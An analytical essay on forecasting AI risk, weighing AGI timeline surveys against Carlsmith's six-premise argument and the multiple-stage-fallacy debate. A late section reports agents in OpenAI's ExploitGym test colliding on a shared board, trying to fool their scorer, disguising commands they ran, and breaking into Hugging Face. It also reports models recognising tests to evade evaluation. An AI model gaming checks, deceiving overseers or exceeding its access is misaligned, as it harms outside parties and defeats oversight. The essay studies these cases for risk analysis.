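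A forecaster can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If METR's "working week" means about 40 hours, the November result is well above her January median but well below her March guess. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks by then and didn't include the stronger models that companies have.

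Superforecasters have since moved somewhat closer to the experts. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed.

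### The wording of the question decides what happens to "never"

In the same spring survey, the institute asked about AGI in two steps, which is close to asking for π and G separately. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

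The institute then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The median answers were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. That assumption excludes the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. To account for it, the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 can be multiplied by the experts' 80% chance of arrival before 2100, which gives about 40%. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

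| Deadline | Experts, assuming AGI before 2100 | Experts, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Without the assumption, the experts' probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057. Their implied probability for 2070 is a little over 60%, close to the 65% that Carlsmith gave his first premise in 2021. The match is partly a coincidence, because this definition of AGI is considerably stricter than Carlsmith's definition of APS systems.

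The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI never arrives, that it arrives after 2100, and that it exists but most of the panel won't call it AGI. Questions about a panel's future opinion are hard to interpret. The institute corrected its first report on the panel and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how it had presented the answers to an earlier question of this kind.

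The large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked some respondents for the probability of a milestone by certain years, and others for the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The AI Futures Project points out that the choice of format had a huge effect on the answers. A researcher who thinks AI has an 85% chance of ever doing every task can express that in the first format by never going above 85%, but has no accurate answer in the second when asked for a 90% date. The survey gives no separate figure for "never" alongside its two headline dates, 2047 and 2116.

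Metaculus users forecast a date by spreading their probability over a range of years, and they can put some of it after the last year. That share combines very late arrival with "never", like the leftover share in Maresca's model. The site usually headlines the median date, which doesn't show how much probability lies beyond the range.

Forecasts can appear to change because the question was asked differently. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an earlier article by Todd, cites a survey in which the median superforecaster gave AGI a 50% chance by 2081. The 2026 panel's figure was 2047, which is 34 years earlier, but it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. If the superforecasters' dates are spread out like the experts', removing that assumption would move their 50% date to the mid-2050s, so the wording would account for about a quarter of the apparent shift.

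### Estimates of Carlsmith's first premise

Very few people have published a probability for Carlsmith's premise that APS systems will be possible and financially feasible by 2070. Twelve reviewers of his report did, and their median is 70%.

| Range | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | David Wallace 10%, Leopold Aschenbrenner 25%, Ben Garfinkel 30% |
| 55% to 65% | Christian Tarsney 55%, Lifland 65%, Neel Nanda 65% |
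| 75% to 77% | Ben Levinstein 75%, Thorstad 75%, Kokotajlo 77% |
| 85% and above | Nate Soares 85%, one anonymous reviewer 90%, another over 99% |

Carlsmith thought a forecast below a certain limit would be "weirdly confident", and Wallace's estimate is at that limit. Thorstad, who rejects the later premises about power-seeking, gave the first premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Like Carlsmith's 65%, these figures don't separate the chance that dangerous capabilities arrive later from the chance that they never arrive.

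Open Philanthropy later paid for a second round of reviews by superforecasters at Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports a median of 80% for the first premise, 15 percentage points above Carlsmith's own estimate.

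The superforecasters also put the probability of AGI by 2070 at only 40%. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he isn't sure the difference justifies such a large gap. One AI specialist in the group gave a separate forecast for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. The superforecasters' answer also depended partly on what counts as an APS system.

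Carlsmith didn't move far towards the superforecasters' overall views, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. When he raised his estimate of the total risk to above 10%, he gave one figure for all six premises together, so we can't tell from it what he now thinks of the first. Neither group of reviewers has repeated the exercise with the evidence from 2026. Forecasts of similar milestones are the best remaining test.

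### Have near deadlines moved more than far ones?

Forecasters who revise their estimates for the next few years rarely publish estimates for 2070 or 2100. Lifland's percentiles for the Automated Coder are the most useful exception. In December 2025 he gave 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Interpolating between these points with a straight line gives 30% by January 2030 and 79% by October 2070, while a curve with a long tail gives 34% and 87%. By August 2026 he had raised his probabilities for those two dates to 50% and 90%.

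| Forecaster and milestone | Near deadline | Far deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, full automation of AI research, January to August 2025 | By 2029: 25% → 15% | By 2033: 50% → 45%, with no figure for 2070 or 2100 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder, December 2025 to August 2026 | By January 2030: 30–34% → 50% | By October 2070: 79–87% → 90% |
| Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher, August to November 2026 | 50% before 2029 → likely in 2027 | No figure |
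| Kokotajlo, premise 1 and then AGI, first review to December 2025 | Median about 2030 both times | 77% by 2070 → 94% by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, AGI, 2023 to 2026 | No figure | By 2070: 40% → probably a little over 60% |
| Panel experts, AGI, 2026 | No figure before 2039 | By 2100: 80%, with no earlier figure |

Lifland's estimate rose by 16 to 20 points for the nearer date and by 3 to 11 for the later one. Greenblatt's fell by 10 points for 2029 and by 5 for 2033, though 2033 is not very far away. Both forecasters changed their estimate more for the nearer date, as we would expect if they already thought arrival would come long before the later one.

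Lifland's older forecasts show the same pattern over a longer period. In 2021 he roughly shared Karnofsky's view that transformative AI had a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. By January 2026 his median for AGI was the start of 2035, so his probability for 2036 had risen by about 40 points, while his probability for 2100 could have risen by at most 33.

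The superforecasters' far estimate, by contrast, rose a great deal. In 2023, superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Three years later, the panel's superforecasters gave it the same chance of arriving by 2047. The size of the rise is uncertain, because the 2070 figure in the table again assumes that the superforecasters' dates are spread out like the experts', and because the two groups contained different people and used different definitions. But one would expect a large rise from people who had placed many of their possible arrival dates in the late 21st century.

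A faster pace alone can't explain Kokotajlo's figures. When he reviewed Carlsmith's report, his median date was 2030 and he gave premise 1 a 77% chance by 2070. In December 2025 his median for AGI was still about 2030, but he gave only a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. The probability he left for very late arrival or "never" had fallen from 23% to 6%, even though the newer forecast had a deadline 20 years earlier and a milestone that is probably harder to reach. The years that had passed without AGI should, by themselves, have made "never" slightly more likely.

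He didn't present this as a revision and gave no reason for it. The most likely reason is in the same December post, where he describes the previous decade as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". This is an argument about ceilings, so it bears on π. He still took two limitations seriously, continual learning and the amount of data that models need, but thought AI might automate research without overcoming either. The forecasts may also differ because his 77% had to allow for a war or a ban that stopped AI research, while his December forecast may not have.

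A direct test would ask each forecaster, before a result is known, what they would predict under different possible results. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot of this kind, in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict how fast progress would be, and how it would affect society, under several hypothetical evaluation results. Also asking whether a dangerous capability would ever arrive would show how much of each forecaster's response to a score is a change in π and how much is a change in the expected date.

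## If the capability premise is nearly certain, where does the uncertainty go?

Complete certainty about premise 1 would raise Carlsmith's original estimate of total risk by less than three percentage points. His six credences multiply to 5.1%. Replacing the 65% for premise 1 with 100% gives 7.9%, the highest estimate any test score could produce by raising premise 1 alone.

Every premise has a limit of this kind.

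| Premise | Credence | Total risk if this premise were certain | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible | 65% | 7.9% | 1.54 times |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 1.25 times |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 12.8% | 2.5 times |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 7.9% | 1.54 times |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% | 2.5 times |
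| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 1.05 times |

Premise 3 is about how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to get AI systems to behave as their makers intend. Raising the credence in it from 40% to 80% would double the total to 10.3%. A forecaster who comes to think that alignment is probably hard therefore changes the total more than one who becomes certain about capability.

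When Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in 2022, he had to revise the later premises too. Even with premise 1 at 100%, the other five would have to raise the estimate by a further factor of at least about 1.27. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains that his original numbers had bothered him. An estimate of 5%, with a 65% chance of APS systems, implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe once such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

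The same essay explains how much more worried a consistent forecaster should expect to become. A passenger on a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign to that effect one mile ahead. The passenger therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign, and should then raise the estimate to 10%. Similarly, under Carlsmith's original credences, his total risk estimate had a 65% chance of rising to 7.9% on news that APS systems were possible, and a 35% chance of falling to zero after a deadline passed without them. Someone whose estimate jumps from 5% to 30% when the systems arrive is either reacting to something besides their arrival or had the wrong estimate before.

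Disagreements about the total come almost entirely from the later premises. Thorstad gave 75% for premise 1 and 0.00002% for the total, partly because he gave premise 3 only 0.1%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave 85% for premise 1 and about 77% for the total. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI risk. If both were certain of premise 1, Thorstad's total would rise to about 0.00003% and Soares's to about 90%.

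### What happens to the missing 35%

People sometimes say that as doubts about capability disappear, the uncertainty moves to the motivational premises, those about what AI systems will aim at (premises 3 and 4 here). The table uses Carlsmith's credences to sort 1,000 possible futures by the first premise that fails in each.

| What happens by 2070 | Premise 1 at 65% | Premise 1 at 100% |
|---|---|---|
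| APS systems don't become possible | 350 | 0 |
| Incentives to build them are weak | 130 | 200 |
| Safe systems aren't much harder to build | 312 | 480 |
| Power-seeking doesn't reach $1 trillion of damage | 73 | 112 |
| Humanity keeps or regains power | 81 | 125 |
| Humanity loses power, but this isn't a catastrophe | 3 | 4 |
| Existential catastrophe | 51 | 79 |

A motivational premise fails in 41% of the futures without a catastrophe in the first column (385 of 949) and in 64% of them in the second. But the credences for premises 3 and 4 are 40% and 65% in both columns. Carlsmith assigned those numbers assuming that premise 1 was true, so learning that it is true gives no reason to change them.

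The motivational premises matter more in the second column because nothing earlier in the chain can prevent a catastrophe. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 50% adds 1.3 percentage points to the total when premise 1 is at 65%, and 2 points when it is at 100%. The forecaster also becomes slightly less sure of the final outcome, because the total moves closer to even odds, from 5.1% to 7.9%.

### When the systems arrive can change the later premises

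The later credences assume that APS systems become possible by 2070, but don't assume a particular year. Each is therefore an average over the possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each date is. News about the speed of progress changes the weights, so it can change the average even if the forecaster's view of what would happen given each date stays the same.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that APS systems first become possible in 2030, a 45% chance that they do in 2060, and a 35% chance that they don't by 2070. After seeing faster progress, the forecaster changes these to 60%, 30% and 10%, so the probability of premise 1 rises from 65% to 90%. The effect on the total risk depends on whether early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival.

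| Illustrative figures | Early arrival is more dangerous | The date makes no difference | Early arrival is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2070 if systems arrive in 2030 | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2070 if systems arrive in 2060 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Total risk before the news | 5.3% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Total risk after the news | 10.5% | 7.2% | 5.4% |

If early arrival is more dangerous, the total doubles. The rise in premise 1 multiplies the total by only 1.38, and the rest of the increase comes from the later premises, whose average product rises from 8.1% to 11.7%. If early arrival is safer, that average falls from 8.2% to 6%, which almost cancels the rise in premise 1. With a larger difference between the dates, such as 2% for 2030 and 11% for 2060, faster progress would reduce the total from 5.4% to 4.5%. The limit of 1.54 therefore applies only if the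 later credences stay fixed.

The main argument for early arrival being more dangerous is that it leaves less time for safety research. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimates that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He guesses that each further year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point, which would make it 42% for arrival in 2030 and 12% for 2060. With those figures, the total in the example rises from 14% to 29%.

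McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and superintelligence is a much higher bar than an APS system. The straight line is also a guess. Progress may slow if researchers find the easiest ideas first, but the number of researchers is growing. Soares agrees about the direction, and would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Most of the survival probability in his estimate comes from the chance that there is more time than he expects.

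The 2070 deadline also makes the arrival date matter for a reason unrelated to safety research. Arrival in 2030 leaves 40 years for a catastrophe to happen and count towards Carlsmith's conclusion, while arrival in 2060 leaves only 10. Some of the extra risk from early arrival could therefore be catastrophes that would otherwise have happened after 2070. Moving them before the deadline raises the probability of Carlsmith's conclusion without making an eventual AI catastrophe more likely.

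However, Carlsmith notes that today's systems provide better evidence about dangerous systems if the dangerous ones arrive soon. McAleese similarly argues that experiments on today's models are more likely to be useful if the first dangerous systems use the same methods, and may be worthless if those systems use methods not yet invented. McAleese also warns that a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up before anyone uses it for advanced AI, could increase the risk.

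These arguments imply that each year of research before an early arrival is more valuable, but not that having fewer years is better. McAleese accounts for the relevance of current research and still expects the risk to fall with time. The case that early arrival is more dangerous is therefore stronger, though how much more dangerous is unknown.

The date may also matter less for premise 3 than for the others. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that the difficulty of alignment seems largely uncorrelated with when AI arrives. If alignment is easy, people could manage it by 2030, and if it is close to impossible, an extra 30 years won't help much. The date matters most if the problem is solvable but takes decades.

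David Wallace, the reviewer who gave premise 1 only 10%, suspected that people would have to understand AI goals fairly well before they could build APS systems. If companies instead build them by scaling up methods they poorly understand, that reason for optimism no longer holds.

### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence about motives

Autonomy evaluations can also provide direct evidence about the motivational premises, because they record how agents behave when trying to succeed. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

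OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent was given a program with a known flaw and told to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flag couldn't be retrieved through that flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a message board in a storage area that the agents shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

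Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They didn't simply submit the answers, because they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

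The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records that would help them understand the scorer. One found working login credentials on the internet and then discovered how to make the company's servers release unrelated files by uploading a malicious dataset. Another ran its own code on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part.

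The incident is clearly evidence about ability, since the agents planned over several days, divided up the work and broke into a real company. It is also evidence about conduct, because the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined to help the group look for a way to cheat. Passing a test is a harmless goal, yet access to somebody else's computers helped with it. This is a small example of the argument that power helps with almost any goal.

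The later investigation found that the agents were mostly seeking information about the scorer. Earlier, in July, Common Dreams had quoted the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that the model "wanted to do well on an exam" and had found hacking the easiest way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described an attempt to steal solutions. Seeking information about the scorer is more worrying in one respect, because the agents were trying to defeat a check on their own behaviour.

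Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account of the investigation, says, however, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests of this technique, aimed at the automated scorer. But a human reviewer would read the same transcripts, so a method of fooling the scorer could fool the reviewer too.

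The incident shows that OpenAI had failed to prevent this behaviour, but not how hard preventing it would have been, so it doesn't establish premise 3. The damage was far below premise 4's threshold of $1 trillion, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

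Even fairly weak evidence about motives can matter as much as certainty about capability. Suppose a forecaster starts with Carlsmith's credences and thinks such an incident was 2.4 times as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false. The probability of premise 3 then rises from 40% to 62%, and the total rises to 7.9%, the same as if only premise 1 had become certain. If premise 1 also becomes certain, the total is about 12%.

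The incident could also lower the credences for premises 4 and 5 if it frightens people into acting. Much of Carlsmith's doubt about premise 4 comes from his expectation that smaller failures will serve as warnings. Soares expects people to fail to act on them. He notes that COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet governments have not ended experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he also pointed to the strong public reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island. OpenAI, the company responsible for the incident, responded by tightening restrictions on its agents after July, but that is little evidence of how governments would respond to a more serious incident.

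### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Impossible tasks are useful for studying motives because an agent can succeed only by cheating. In a similar case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI has built an automated monitor to count such attempts, but warns that the monitor can miss some.

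Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because a model that would seek power in real use has an incentive to behave well when it detects a test. Models are already good at telling tests from real use. In Needham and colleagues' 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% at this, compared with 92% for people.

If a model can recognise a test, passing it can be much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model would seek power in real use. Suppose also that a well-behaved model always passes a certain test, and that a power-seeking model always passes if it recognises the test but only 10% of the time if it doesn't.

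| Illustrative share of tests the model recognises | Chance that a power-seeking model passes | Chance that the model is power-seeking, after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 55% | 27% |
| 80% | 82% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |

If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that it is power-seeking from 40% to 6%. If it recognises 80% of tests, a pass lowers that chance only to 35%. (Needham and colleagues' 83% measures how well a model ranks pairs of transcripts, not the share of tests it would recognise.) Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them, and a model that can spot one company's tests by their style may recognise nearly all of them.

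Progress in situational awareness can therefore raise confidence in premise 1 while making reassuring evidence about premises 3 and 4 less convincing. It doesn't by itself make bad motives more likely. The more a forecaster had relied on good test behaviour as evidence of safety, the more worried they should become.

Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The ExploitGym agents knew that a scorer would judge them, and they tried to deceive it. Their misbehaviour was easy to find partly because they wrote out their plans on the message board and in their reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, argues that the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust AI systems with long, autonomous tasks. It also examines how that oversight could weaken as they become more capable.

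METR wants companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to identify the motives behind an incident and how training and deployment produced them. The answers would bear on premise 3 much more directly than another doubling of the time horizon would.

### Does multiplying six premises understate the risk?

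Some critics think the way Carlsmith built the argument makes the product too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, calls the mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". In Soares's version, people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step something like 50%. Six such steps multiply to 1.6%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, so Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

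Soares argues that credences should become more extreme further along the chain, because if the early steps come true, some underlying cause probably makes the later ones likely too. His own estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with quick guesses for all six. He took the difference as a sign that even he hadn't fully allowed for this connection between the steps.

Carlsmith accepts part of this, warning in his report that people may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true and may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false, so he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The number of steps made little difference to his estimate, but this is a weak check because he was already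 used to the longer version.

His main reply is that some conclusions do require many things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Someone who gave that a single overall probability might overlook how many unlikely events it involves. He makes the same point in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. If several premises share a cause, he would rather make that cause a premise of its own than abandon the method.

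Soares agrees that some arguments have this structure, but thinks the argument for survival does too. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. If those conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. That is a good objection to the example, but it also shows how much the result can depend on which outcome is treated as requiring several conditions.

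Carlsmith's later change of mind gives Soares some support. The credences after premise 1 were supposed to assume that APS systems existed, but when Carlsmith pictured such systems more vividly, the implied 8% risk seemed too low to him. This is the failure of imagination he had warned about in his report. Anyone who assigns these numbers before the systems exist could make the same mistake, and would then find news of their arrival more alarming than the original credences imply it should be.

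A forecaster can look for the same mistake by assuming that APS systems will be possible by 2070 and estimating the risk of catastrophe directly, without breaking it into steps. With Carlsmith's credences, the estimate should be close to 7.9%. If it is 25%, either the direct estimate is too high or at least one of the five later credences is too low, and more evidence about capability alone won't show which.
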